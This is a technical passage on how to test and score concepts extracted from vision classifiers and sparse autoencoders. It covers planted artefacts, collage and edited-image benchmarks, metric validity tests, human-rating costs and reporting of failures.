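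People are the right judges of whether a name is clear and whether an explanation helps them. But their approval of a component shouldn't decide whether it stays on the list, because they are poor judges of what a classifier uses, as the basketball jerseys show. If the disagreement itself is the problem, it may be better to change the model than to remove strange concepts from the list. Mahner and colleagues cite studies in which training networks to match human similarity judgements made them more robust and improved their performance on unfamiliar data. The concepts extracted from such a network might also be easier to recognise.

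## Tests in which the right answer is known

Disputes about missing or unexpected concepts are hard to settle because nobody has an independent record of what the classifier learned. Researchers can create one by adding an artefact to the training images of one class and confirming that the classifier relies on it. They can then check whether an extraction method finds the artefact. They can also assemble images from known objects, or change one attribute of a photograph and see which components respond.

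The planted artefact is the only one of these designs that also shows that the model uses the feature. With collages and edited photographs, a researcher still needs a linear probe to check whether the model encodes the difference at all.

### Artefacts added to the training images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used three artefacts: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. Their images were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. For example, they trained a classifier to sort hand X-rays into five age groups after putting the tag on images from one of the groups, "pre-puberty".

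To confirm that the classifier relied on the tag, they added the tag to X-rays that the classifier had assigned to other groups. They counted it as relying on the tag if it then moved more than 85% of these X-rays to "pre-puberty". For the normal classifiers they trained for comparison, this rate was below 10% for every artefact and every class.

The concept method they tested, TCAV, scores concepts that the user supplies. For the hand X-rays, these were six regions that a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist. When the user also supplied the tag or the stripes as a concept, the scores showed that the classifier relied on them. The blur was hard to detect even when the user tested for it directly.

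The scores for the wrist and the other regions did not differ significantly between the normal classifier and the one that relied on an artefact. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but a user who did not supply the artefact would have had little reason to suspect a problem. TCAV did at least avoid false alarms on the normal classifiers, whereas heatmaps often highlighted the tag even when the classifier did not use it.

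Adebayo and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, usually with an explanation, and said whether they would recommend the classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some were warned about possible artefacts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Relies on an artefact, no warning | Relies on an artefact, warning |
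|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the faulty classifier, and only when warned. The warning also lowered that group's rating of the normal classifier from 4 to 3, so general suspicion may partly explain why it rejected the faulty one.

Automatic extraction should help here because the user doesn't have to suspect the tag. However, when Adebayo and colleagues ran ACE's segmentation step on images with the artefacts, it isolated the tag in only 25% of them and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur. At that rate, about 12 or 13 of ACE's 50 images would yield a segment of the tag. Even if each of them yielded one at all three resolutions, there would be at most 39 segments. ACE requires more than 50 segments to keep such a cluster,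 so it would drop this one unless other segments had joined it.

This check covered only ACE's segmentation. CRAFT uses rectangular crops, so it doesn't depend on an algorithm finding the tag's outline, and blur is visible in any crop of the background. CRAFT might therefore find the blur more easily, as the "bokeh detector" in the ResNet50 study suggests.

Planted features may be easier to find than natural ones. The hospital tag looks much the same each time, occurs in one class and dominates the classifier's decision. The people in the tench photographs vary in appearance, are missing from some of the photographs and are only part of what the classifier uses. Missing the tag is therefore strong evidence against a method, but finding it is weaker evidence that the method would find the people in the tench photographs. Researchers can make the test harder by putting the tag on only some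 of the class's images or by making it fainter, and can record when the method stops reporting it.

### Collages of known objects

The collage benchmark in *Archetypal SAE* tests whether an SAE gives each object its own latent. Fel and colleagues generated pictures of objects such as gems, birds and watches, and combined them into 12 datasets of collages. Each dataset has 9 to 20 different objects, and each collage shows four. They ran the collages through a vision model and trained an SAE on its activations, with as many latents as there were objects.

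For object j, they score the SAE by its best latent:

accuracy(j) = highest share of images on which "latent i is above λ" matches "object j is present"

The search covers every latent i and every threshold λ. Two objects could share a latent, but that latent would respond when only one of them was present, which would lower its accuracy for both.

Top-k SAEs averaged between 0.81 and 0.83 across four vision models, and archetypal SAEs, whose directions have to be weighted averages of real activations, averaged between 0.95 and 0.96. These numbers make the ordinary SAEs look better than they were. If a dataset has c objects and each collage shows four of them, a given object is absent from most collages, and a latent that never activates has an accuracy of

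1 − 4/c

which is 0.56 for 9 objects and 0.80 for 20. One of the other methods, convex factorisation, scored between 0.61 and 0.81 on the different datasets with ResNet50, which is about what such a latent would get. With 20 objects, an accuracy of 0.82 removes only a tenth of the silent latent's errors, while 0.95 removes three quarters. The ordinary SAEs probably missed most of the objects, and the archetypal ones found most of them. Precision and recall for each object would have shown this directly.

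The success of the archetypal SAEs is a little surprising. In the earlier example with fur and grass, the same restriction ruled out pure concepts because every crop was a mixture, and every collage is also a mixture. The archetypal SAEs probably succeed because a weighted average can cover many collages. Averaging all the collages with a ruby evens out the other objects, so the ruby distinguishes the result from the overall average. This works because the objects appear in random combinations. If every ruby came with an emerald, no average could separate them, and many things in ordinary photographs do appear together.

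The benchmark is also easier than real extraction because the number of latents matches the number of objects, and nobody knows how many objects a real dataset contains.

### Matching an attribute to several latents

Human annotations are the closest thing to a known answer for natural photographs. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared SAE latents with the 312 annotated attributes of the CUB bird photographs and with the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, which contains photographs of everyday scenes. They trained four types of SAE, with between 128 and 4,096 latents, on activations from CLIP and DINOv2.

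Scoring each attribute by its single best latent would count a concept as missed if the SAE had split it. Klotz and colleagues therefore match each attribute to a small group of latents. They reduce every latent to "active" or "inactive" on each image, and the algorithm then builds the group one latent at a time:

1. Start with an empty group and a list of all the images that have the attribute.
2. Find the latent whose active images best match the list.
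3. Add it to the group. The group counts as active on an image if any of its latents is active, which is a logical OR.
4. Remove the images on which the new latent is active from the list, so that the next latent has to cover different ones.
5. Repeat until the group has three latents. Stop sooner if a new latent fails to raise the group's F1 for the attribute, and leave that latent out.

Step 2 can use F1, but a version that favours precision worked better:

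F(β) = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall), with β = 0.5

Low recall matters less at this step because other latents can cover the images that one latent misses, but a false alarm stays in the group permanently.

Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 bird photographs show striped wings. Three invented latents respond as follows, and B and C are never active on the same photograph.

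| Latent | Active images | Of these, striped wings | F1 | F(0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 220 | 150 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| B | 100 | 90 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

A single-latent match would pick A, with an F1 of 0.71. The group method starts with B, which leaves 110 striped birds on the list. It adds C next because C covers 60 of them with only 20 false alarms. Together, B and C are active on 180 photographs, 150 of them striped, for an F1 of 0.79. If the next latent added 10 striped birds and 40 other photographs, F1 would fall to 0.74, so the algorithm would stop at two latents.

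Without step 4, the method would tend to collect latents that all respond to the same images. Klotz and colleagues compared their algorithm with taking the ten latents with the highest individual F1. For one type of SAE with 2,048 latents, tested on COCO, the chance-corrected score was 0.16 for the top ten latents and 0.40 for their algorithm. They settled on three latents because larger groups added little. When they allowed up to 20, the algorithm selected five or fewer for half of the bird attributes.

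OR works when an SAE has split a concept by cases, as in the earlier example of dogs, but not when several latents express the concept only in combination. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a "striped belly", which an SAE might represent with one latent for stripes and one for bellies. "Stripes or belly" would also cover plain bellies and striped wings, so this attribute needs AND. (Their formula for the average score shows AND, but the algorithm and the later test with edited images use OR.) A low score can therefore mean that the SAE represents an attribute in a way that the matching cannot express.

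### Photographs with one change

Like a probe, a latent can match "striped wings" just because most of the striped birds are woodpeckers. To rule this out, Klotz and colleagues made pairs of images meant to differ in only one respect.

For the bird pairs, called synCUB, they gave the image editor Flux2 a photograph of one bird and an image of another with the desired attribute. The editor might change a plain breast to a spotted one while keeping the species, pose and background, so each edit adds one attribute and removes another. For synCOCO they only removed objects, such as an umbrella from a street scene, because adding objects would often have produced implausible pictures.

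The score depends on how the matched groups respond. For each pair, a group's change is +1 if the group switches on after the edit, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same. Δadd is the average change for the added attribute, and Δrem is the average for the removed one.

TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem

(TAPA stands for "targeted attribute perturbation alignment".) Suppose that in 100 pairs the added attribute's latents switch on in 60 and off in 5, and the removed attribute's latents switch off in 40 and on in 2. Then

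Δadd = (60 − 5) / 100 = 0.55

Δrem = (2 − 40) / 100 = −0.38

TAPAScore = 0.55 − (−0.38) = 0.93

The maximum is 2, so 0.93 is a little under half of a perfect SAE's score. On synCOCO the maximum is 1, because nothing is added and Δadd counts as zero. Scores from the two datasets are therefore not directly comparable.

The score also does not distinguish between causes of failure. In the example, the added attribute's latents did not change in 35 pairs. They may have stayed inactive, which is a miss, or they may have already been active before the edit, which is a false alarm on the original photograph. A researcher who wants to repair the SAE should count these separately.

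### Whether the editor changed only one thing

Image editors often change more or less than they should. For synCOCO, Klotz and colleagues used a classifier to check whether the object was gone, then manually inspected every pair that passed. They rejected 36% of these, mostly because part of the object was still there. Of the 9,000 generated pairs, 2,534 remained.

The checks on synCUB were looser. The authors inspected only the pairs that a classifier had flagged and kept 2,933 of 3,063. In a later blind check, they rejected 10.7% of a sample of unflagged pairs, so roughly one in ten unflagged pairs is probably faulty. They also rejected 20.7% of a sample of flagged pairs, although the original inspection had removed only about 8% of the flagged pairs, so the judgement of whether an edit is good seems to depend on who makes it and when.

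Klotz and colleagues also measured how often latents changed for attributes that the edit should have left alone. This happened in 21% of cases on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO, which they consider low. Such changes should not inflate the TAPAScore much if they go in both directions about equally often and so cancel out. But 21% is not negligible, and one cannot tell from this figure whether the editor altered something else in the picture or the latents responded to the wrong thing.

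### Results for trained and untrained SAEs

Klotz and colleagues compared trained SAEs with two controls, an untrained SAE and random activations, similar to the controls for spurious concepts. Their matching score was clearly lower in both controls, and the TAPAScore was nearly zero.

Some common scores did not reliably separate trained from untrained SAEs. The monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a latent's images are, was nearly the same for both. A score based on how well latents predict attributes separated them on COCO but not on the birds. A third score, which measures how well an SAE preserves the neighbourhoods of the original activations, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Random projections often keep neighbours together, so this score is a poor guide to whether latents have meaning. The comparison is slightly unfair to the first two scores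 because their designers didn't intend them to be averaged over a whole SAE.

Larger dictionaries match more attributes by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the untrained SAE's matching score from the trained one's. Even after this correction, groups of up to three latents in the trained SAEs consistently matched the annotations better than single latents, which supports the idea that SAEs split visual concepts across several latents.

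With CLIP activations, however, all four types of SAE stayed well below linear probes trained on the same activations. The activations therefore contained attribute information that the matching could not find in the latents. By the activation standard, the SAEs missed these concepts, although the probes had the advantage of labels. The information could still be in the strength of the latents, which the matching ignores, or spread over more than three of them. Klotz and colleagues tried a matching method that uses the strengths. It did about as well on COCO with small and medium dictionaries, but its scores on the birds were close to zero.

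The effect of dictionary size depended on the test. For top-k SAEs on the CLIP bird activations, the match with the annotations improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, matching improved for all four types until about 512 to 1,024 latents and then levelled off, while the response to edits eventually declined for three of them.

The Matryoshka SAE, whose nested dictionary should reduce absorption, was the exception on COCO. Its response improved up to 2,048 latents, although it was weaker overall than the other types' responses. With DINOv2 the declines were milder, and on the bird images the Matryoshka SAE responded best at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues recommend medium-sized dictionaries, which is reasonable for CLIP but less clearly right for other encoders.

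Larger dictionaries may match concepts well but respond poorly to image edits because they have room for narrow latents that track a species or a type of scene. A woodpecker latent would match "striped wings" in ordinary photographs but would not respond when an editor paints stripes on a cardinal. This explanation is a guess, but one COCO example fits it. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the four images that most activated the latent matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis, and one of them had no visible ball.

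### What the annotations leave out

These tests cannot detect a missed concept if nobody annotated it. If a bird model encodes background blur and the SAE misses it, none of the scores above change. A latent that matches none of the 312 attributes may be noise or may represent something outside the list. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of these latents represent low-level or background features.

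Annotation errors also look like errors in the SAE. For "striped breast", the top-activating images fitted the name, but the labels were sometimes wrong. The SAE was really at fault for "orange upperparts", where three of the four top-activating images showed birds with orange feathers on the underside. The latents had detected the colour but not its position. For "purple underparts", none of the four images showed the attribute, probably because it is so rare in the collection that the SAE never learned a latent for it.

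Planted artefacts avoid this problem because the researcher knows exactly which images contain them, but they test only the few features that someone planted. Measuring how much an extraction method misses in total requires a complete list of what the model encodes, and nobody has one for a real vision model.

### Birds with a substituted attribute

For concept bottleneck models, the question is whether each neuron responds to what its name describes. Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025), in *SUB*, generated pictures of familiar birds with one unfamiliar attribute, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. The benchmark has 38,400 images, covering 33 species, 32 attributes and 768 combinations of the two. (Klotz and colleagues took the species for synCUB from it.)

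Ordinary image generators tend to draw a normal blue jay when asked for one with a yellow crown. They start from random noise and remove it step by step, predicting at each step the noise to remove. Bader and colleagues ran two generations from the same noise, one for a blue jay with a yellow crown and one for any bird with a yellow crown. At each step, they averaged the two predictions wherever they were similar. They loosened this link as the pictures took shape and discarded the second picture at the end.

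For each combination, the researchers made 500 images and kept the 50 that a vision-language model rated most likely to show the new attribute. People then checked samples, and the researchers dropped attributes and combinations that often failed.

The table shows how often each model reported the new attribute and how often it still reported the replaced one. The last column gives accuracy for the same attributes on CUB's own test photographs.

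| Model | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the old one | Accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, two parts trained separately | 40.8% | 48.4% | 95.9% |
| Bottleneck, two parts trained together | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.1% |
| Bottleneck, one network per concept | 0.4% | 0.0% | 78.3% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 79.4% |

Both of the standard bottleneck models were more likely to report the attribute that was gone than the one in the picture. Their high accuracy on CUB is misleading because the majority-vote labels reward a model for recognising the species. In one example, the model's concepts for the altered blue jay were exactly those of the ordinary species. (The figure for people on CUB is how often the annotators' labels for single photographs agreed with the majority for the species.)

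The first two columns need to be read together, as the bottleneck with one network per concept shows. It never reported an old attribute, but only because it almost never reported any attribute. It was still right on 78.3% of CUB's labels. The concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number, did best. It reported the new attribute more than three times as often as the old one, so its predictions depend at least partly on the picture, but it missed more than half of the new attributes.

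Bader and colleagues point out that every bottleneck model fell below the 50% chance level, which is the score expected from guessing each attribute at random. But most attributes are absent from most birds, so a model that has learned to predict that attributes are absent will fall below 50% without any particular confusion about species. The comparison between new and old attributes is better evidence that the models rely on species.

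The generated pictures could be part of the problem, since the models had learned from photographs. Species seem to remain recognizable in generated pictures, because the researchers chose only species that an existing classifier identified in all 20 test pictures generated for each, but attributes might not. A useful control would run the same bottleneck models on generated birds with nothing substituted. If the models reliably detected a blue jay's blue crown in those pictures, the unfamiliar combination would have to explain the failure.

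The same weakness affects the models that developers use to annotate concepts. Bader and colleagues had six image-and-text encoders, including versions of CLIP, choose one of an attribute's possible values, such as a crown colour, or none of them. The best encoder chose the new value 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. Each encoder chose the old value in 18% to 27% of cases, about two to three times as often as guessing would.

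## How to score a concept, and how to check the score

Researchers know the right answer when they have planted an artefact or edited a photograph, but they don't for most extracted concepts. For example, a researcher may have to use a large collection of ordinary photographs to judge how well the label "striped wings" fits a latent. The most common check is whether the latent's top-activating images show striped wings.

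### What the strongest images leave out

That check leaves out the striped birds that the latent misses, as well as its weaker responses, which are often the wrong ones.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how little of a neuron's effect on the network occurs on the images that activate it most. They switched off the neurons of a ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how much accuracy and loss changed on each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

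| Images, from the strongest down | Share of all images | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% |

Each of the top 15 images matters about nine times as much as an average image, but together they account for less than 0.3% of the neuron's effect. (An SAE latent is zero on most images and has no effect there, so its strongest images probably account for more.)

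A neuron may also respond weakly to a different concept from the one that activates it most. One neuron in the network's last block responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals.

Some evaluations reuse the images that produced the label. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* had a large vision-language model name each latent from its top five images. It then used CLIP to check whether the name matched those five images better than the other latents' names did. On the strictest version of this check, 45% of the new names passed, compared with 15% for an earlier method. The new names clearly describe the five images better, but the check doesn't include any other images that activate the latent. For latents that respond to text, the same paper used randomly sampled sentences, which is a harder test.

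### How rarity changes a score

Suppose that a "striped wings" component responds to 90% of the photographs that show striped wings and to 5% of those that don't. Its recall is 0.90, but its precision depends on the share of photographs, s, that show striped wings:

precision = 0.90s / (0.90s + 0.05(1 − s))

| Photographs with striped wings | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.67 | 0.77 |
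| 1% | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.03 |

If 1% of 10,000 photographs show striped wings, the component responds to 90 of those 100 and to 495 of the other 9,900, so most of its responses are false alarms. A test set that is half positive hides this problem because it contains far too few photographs without striped wings. Meissen and colleagues used test sets of half active and half inactive images, so their scores are probably too high for the names of rarely active latents.

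Small test sets hide errors too. If the true false-alarm rate is 3%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 100 photographs is

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A component that makes no errors on 100 photographs could still have a true error rate of about 3%. If the concept occurs in 1% of images, a component with a recall of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 3% has a precision of only 0.23.

Precision can be estimated without looking at thousands of negatives, by drawing the test images from those on which the component is active. If 15 of 100 such images show striped wings, the precision is about 0.15. Recall is harder to estimate. The component above is inactive on 9,415 photographs, 10 of which show striped wings, and a random sample of 100 from the 9,415 will most likely contain none of those 10. But a sample of 100 might also contain none if 3% of the 9,415, or about 280 photographs, showed striped wings,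 and recall would then be 0.24.

If the concept never occurs in the probe dataset, recall can't be measured. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about importance scores and proposes a method that tracks the uncertainty in each concept's score. Precision and recall need uncertainty intervals for the same reason.

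### Two tests for the scores themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 scores for judging labels. Its framework, NeuronEval, represents an evaluation as two lists with one entry per image. One list gives the component's activation, and the other gives the presence of the concept named in the label. A score is a function of the two lists. Evaluations can differ in the function, the images, the units (such as pixels instead of whole images) and the source of the second list, which can be annotators, a model or the prompts given to an image generator. Evaluations from 19 studies fit this framework.

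They illustrate the problem using six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that responds only to pets.

| Label | Active images that the label fits | Images fitting the label that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

"Animal" scores as well as "pet" on the share of active images that the label fits, and "dog" and "cat" score as well as "pet" on the share of fitting images that are active. Of the three measures, only IoU gives the right label, "pet", the highest score.

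Most studies with people show them images on which the component is active and ask about the label, so they measure the share of those images that the label fits, or something close to it. Oikarinen and colleagues call this share recall. It is the same as Meissen and colleagues' label recall, which is also the component's precision. It ignores every image on which the component is inactive, so a study of this kind would accept the label "animal".

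The two tests start from a component whose correct label is known and alter the list marking which images show the concept. In the missing-labels test, each positive entry has a 50% chance of becoming negative, as if the label were too narrow. The extra-labels test turns random negative entries into positive ones until the number of positives has about doubled, as if the label were too broad. A useful score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues pass a score if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of components. They require this both for real components from vision and language models and for simulated ones that match their concept perfectly. The table gives the share of real components for which the score fell.

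| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Passes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96% | 99% | Passes |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| Active images that the label fits | 99% | 0% | Fails |
| Images fitting the label that are active | 46% | 100% | Fails |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 95% | 59% | Fails |
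| Difference in mean activation | 60% | 99% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fails |
| Correlation on top and random images only | 88% | 60% | Fails |

Most of the failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a component matches a concept perfectly and the concept occurs in 0.1% of images. Removing half of the positive labels lowers the component's accuracy from 1 to 0.9995, which is too small a drop to count. It lowers F1 from 1 to 0.67, however rare the concept is.

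The last row of the table matters because its sampling method is popular. "Top-and-random" sampling takes half of the test images from the component's strongest responses and half at random from the whole collection. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. If an overly broad label wrongly covers an extra 1% of images, the chance that none of the 25 random images is among them is 0.99²⁵, or 78%. The broad label then scores the same as the right one.

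Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on neurons whose concept is known, mostly from the final layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for a class. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation did best at 0.88, and F1 and IoU each reached 0.81. The share of active images that the label fits reached 0.67, and correlation on top and random images reached 0.66. They acknowledge that neurons in earlier layers may behave differently.

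They present the two tests as a minimum requirement. Deleting labels at random is artificial, although using real broader categories instead of random extra labels gave almost identical results. A score can pass both tests and still favour the label "boat" for a latent that responds to water, if boats and water usually occur together. Edited image pairs are better at exposing this error.

*CoSy* generates images from a label and compares the component's responses to them with its responses to ordinary photographs. Some of those photographs will also show the concept but be unlabelled, so the set of positives is always incomplete. Such evaluations tend to use scores that barely change when positives are unlabelled, and these scores penalise overly narrow labels too little. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest calculating F1 by using generated images to measure how often the concept activates the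 component, and people's judgements to measure how often the images that activate it show the concept.

### What a fuller human check costs

Studies with people keep to the top images partly because it is cheap. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, put the cost of having three people check every image in a dataset for a single label at about $600. They reduced this by estimating the correlation from a sample. First, they standardise each image's activation and an estimate from SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, of whether the image shows the concept. The probability of choosing an image is then roughly proportional to

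|standardised activation × standardised SigLIP estimate|

This method favours images likely to affect the correlation, and corrects for that by giving each judgement less weight the more the method favoured its image. Top-and-random sampling also favours strong responses but does not correct for it. With the correction, Oikarinen and colleagues needed about one-thirtieth as many images as with uniform random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

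They also had to deal with mistakes by the raters, who came from Amazon Mechanical Turk and were wrong 13% of the time even on clear concepts such as "lizard". If 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard, one such rater would correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark about 1,290 others. A majority vote among three raters helps less than one might expect. When two of the three say "present" for a concept that occurs in 1% of images, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is there as

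(0.87² × 0.13 × 0.01) / (0.87² × 0.13 × 0.01 + 0.13² × 0.87 × 0.99) ≈ 0.06

If all three say "present", the probability is 0.75. Using these probabilities instead of votes cut the number of ratings needed about fivefold further. Together, the two savings reduced the cost of a large comparison of naming methods from an estimated $108,000 to $720.

The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If they make the same mistake, such as taking a rufous belly for a red one, the formula overstates how certain their answer is. The best sampling results relied on SigLIP, so a concept that SigLIP recognises poorly needs a larger sample.

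### A score from image captions

A language model can replace the people altogether. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a score from research on language models to SAEs for vision:

1. A vision-language model, LLaVA 1.5, writes a caption for each square of a 4-by-4 grid laid over an image.
2. For one latent, the method collects the ten images with the highest average activation.
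3. A language model from Google's Gemma family reads the captions for five of them, along with the latent's activation on each square, scaled from 0 to 10. It writes an explanation, such as that the latent responds to green vegetation.
4. The same model then gets the captions for the other five images and for five random ones. Using only the explanation, it predicts the activation on each of the 160 squares.
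5. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions in one of their set-ups. The average score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the score depends on what the captions describe.

They compared the model with people on two latents, one for branches and one for water. After removing participants with missing or very vague explanations, they had 16 people, who wrote their own explanations and predicted activations by looking at the images. Over 14 images, the model's scores and the people's had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 0.87. (They analysed six further images separately because the latent was inactive on every square.)

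The interval runs from almost no relationship to a very close one. The comparison is also between images, so it suggests that the model and the people found the same images difficult. Researchers would use the score to compare latents or whole SAEs. Both the model and the people scored higher on water than on branches, but two latents are too few to show whether the score ranks latents as people would.

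Chiaburu and colleagues then computed this score and six common ones for 27 combinations of SAE, image encoder and dataset. The common scores included how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, how many latents are active and how similar the dictionary's directions are to each other. Only three of the 21 pairs of scores had a correlation above 0.6 or below -0.6, and only one of those three correlations had the sign that theory predicts. None of the three involved the caption-based score or the monosemanticity score, although both are meant to measure interpretability directly. For one encoder, the SAE's latents were more interpretable than the encoder's own neurons by the caption-based score (0.35 against 0.28) but less interpretable by the monosemanticity score (0.050 against 0.060).

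Some of the disagreement may come from how they calculated monosemanticity. Their formula adds up the similarity of all pairs of images, weighted by the latent's activation on both, and divides by the number of pairs. A latent that is fully active on 1% of images and zero on the rest can't score above about 0.0001, even if all its images are identical. The measure therefore penalises latents that are rarely active as well as those with mixed meanings. Two of the three types of SAE were also unusually dense. About half of the latents were active on a typical patch in one type and a fifth in the other, whereas Jacquier and colleagues allowed at most 128 of 8,192. The results are a good reason not to rely on any one of these scores, but they may not hold for sparser SAEs.

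The caption-based score has the sampling problem described above, since half of its test images are top-activating and half are random. With only five random images, a label that wrongly covers an extra 1% of images would go undetected 95% of the time. The grid helps somewhat, because a top-activating image also contains squares on which the latent is weak. A label as broad as "outdoor scene" would predict high activations on those squares, which would lower its score. But only other photographs could show that a latent labelled "branches" responds only to bare branches.

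This sampling favours generic labels, which matters because Chiaburu and colleagues found that most of the common terms in the model's explanations were rather generic. The study with people can't show whether the score is biased, because the participants saw the same mixture of top and random images. If it is biased, its disagreement with the other scores is weaker evidence against them. The other scores also disagree with each other, and that disagreement doesn't depend on the captions or on this sample.

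Oikarinen and Weng argue for using different models to write the explanation and to predict from it, because a misunderstanding that both steps share will not lower the score. For example, if Gemma takes "barred" to mean "spotted", it will describe the latent wrongly and then predict its activations correctly from the wrong word. A captioning error can have the same effect, because both steps use LLaVA's captions.

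### A protocol

These problems suggest the following order of work for a component and its label.

1. **Sample at random across the whole activation range, including zero.** Use new images that played no part in naming. Divide them by how strongly the component responds, and divide the inactive ones by whether a cheap vision-language model reports the concept. Then draw at random within each group and record the group's size.

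2. **Estimate both error rates.** Weight each group by its size, and give an interval for the share of responses that are wrong and for the share of true cases that the component misses.

In an invented example, a "striped wings" latent is active on 2,000 of 100,000 photographs, and people check 100 from each group.

| Group | Photographs | Striped wings in the 100 checked | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
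| Active, strongest tenth | 200 | 95 | 190 |
| Active, the rest | 1,800 | 60 | 1,080 |
| Inactive, but the vision-language model reports stripes | 3,000 | 20 | 600 |
| Inactive, no stripes reported | 95,000 | 0 | 0 to 2,850 |

Precision over all active photographs is 1,270/2,000, or 0.64, although the strongest responses alone would give 0.95. The best estimate of recall is 1,270/1,870, or 0.68, but it could be as low as 0.27 because of the last group. Checking 1,000 photographs from that group and again finding no stripes would raise the lower limit to 0.59, so most of the effort should go there.

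3. **Score a random baseline in the same way.** Giving the latent another latent's label tests the naming step, while searching an untrained SAE of the same size for its best match tests the extraction. The baseline can be surprisingly hard to beat. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of neurons in a language model by intervening on the neurons they pointed to. On most tasks the effect was about the same as for randomly chosen neurons.

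4. **Repeat the work with different seeds.** Retraining the SAE shows whether the component comes back. To test the label, *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reruns the naming method on resampled data and counts how often each concept wins. It then reports a set of likely concepts in place of a single best guess, with a statistical guarantee that the set contains the right one. The guarantee holds only if the right concept was on the list of candidates. If "water" wins 60 of 100 runs and "boat" wins 35, a reader should see both.

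5. **Use a judge other than the model that wrote the label.** The judge should look at the images themselves, without seeing the activations, and people should check a sample of its answers. How far people agree with each other, measured by kappa, limits how closely any judge can match them. Even a good judge needs help with rare concepts. In the example above, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 1% would report about 950 misses among the 95,000 photographs that contain none, and the estimated recall would fall from 0.68 to 0.45. People should therefore confirm every miss that the judge reports in that group.

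## How to document a failure

Carefully checking a component does little to help readers if the paper contains only selected images and one sentence about failures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, criticizes existing work for often reporting results on carefully selected examples, or on capabilities where a method performs well.

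Suppose a paper on a bird classifier shows six convincing latents and adds that "a few latents were hard to interpret". The researchers may have looked at 20 latents or 3,000, so "a few" could be a large share of them or almost none. If the six don't include striped wings, readers can't tell whether the researchers searched for that concept and failed to find it or never searched. And unless the paper gives the seed and the number of a bad latent, nobody else can examine it to find out what went wrong.

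Surveys can also leave out details of failures. Sinha and Zhang compare ten concept-based model designs by marking each with a tick or a cross for six properties, such as protection against leakage. A developer can't tell from a cross how many concepts leaked or in which images.

### Existing forms of documentation

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document of one or two pages to accompany a released model. Its nine sections include the model's intended use, its training and evaluation data, and known caveats. For classifiers, the paper recommends reporting four error rates for each relevant group, with confidence intervals and the decision threshold. In its example, a smile detector had a much higher false discovery rate for older men than for other groups, so many of the older men it marked as smiling were not.

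The invented "striped wings" component shows why one rate is not enough:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate (responses that are wrong) | 30 / 150 | 20% |
| False negative rate (striped birds that it misses) | 80 / 200 | 40% |
| False positive rate (other birds that it responds to) | 30 / 800 | 3.75% |
| False omission rate (silent cases that are striped birds) | 80 / 850 | 9.4% |

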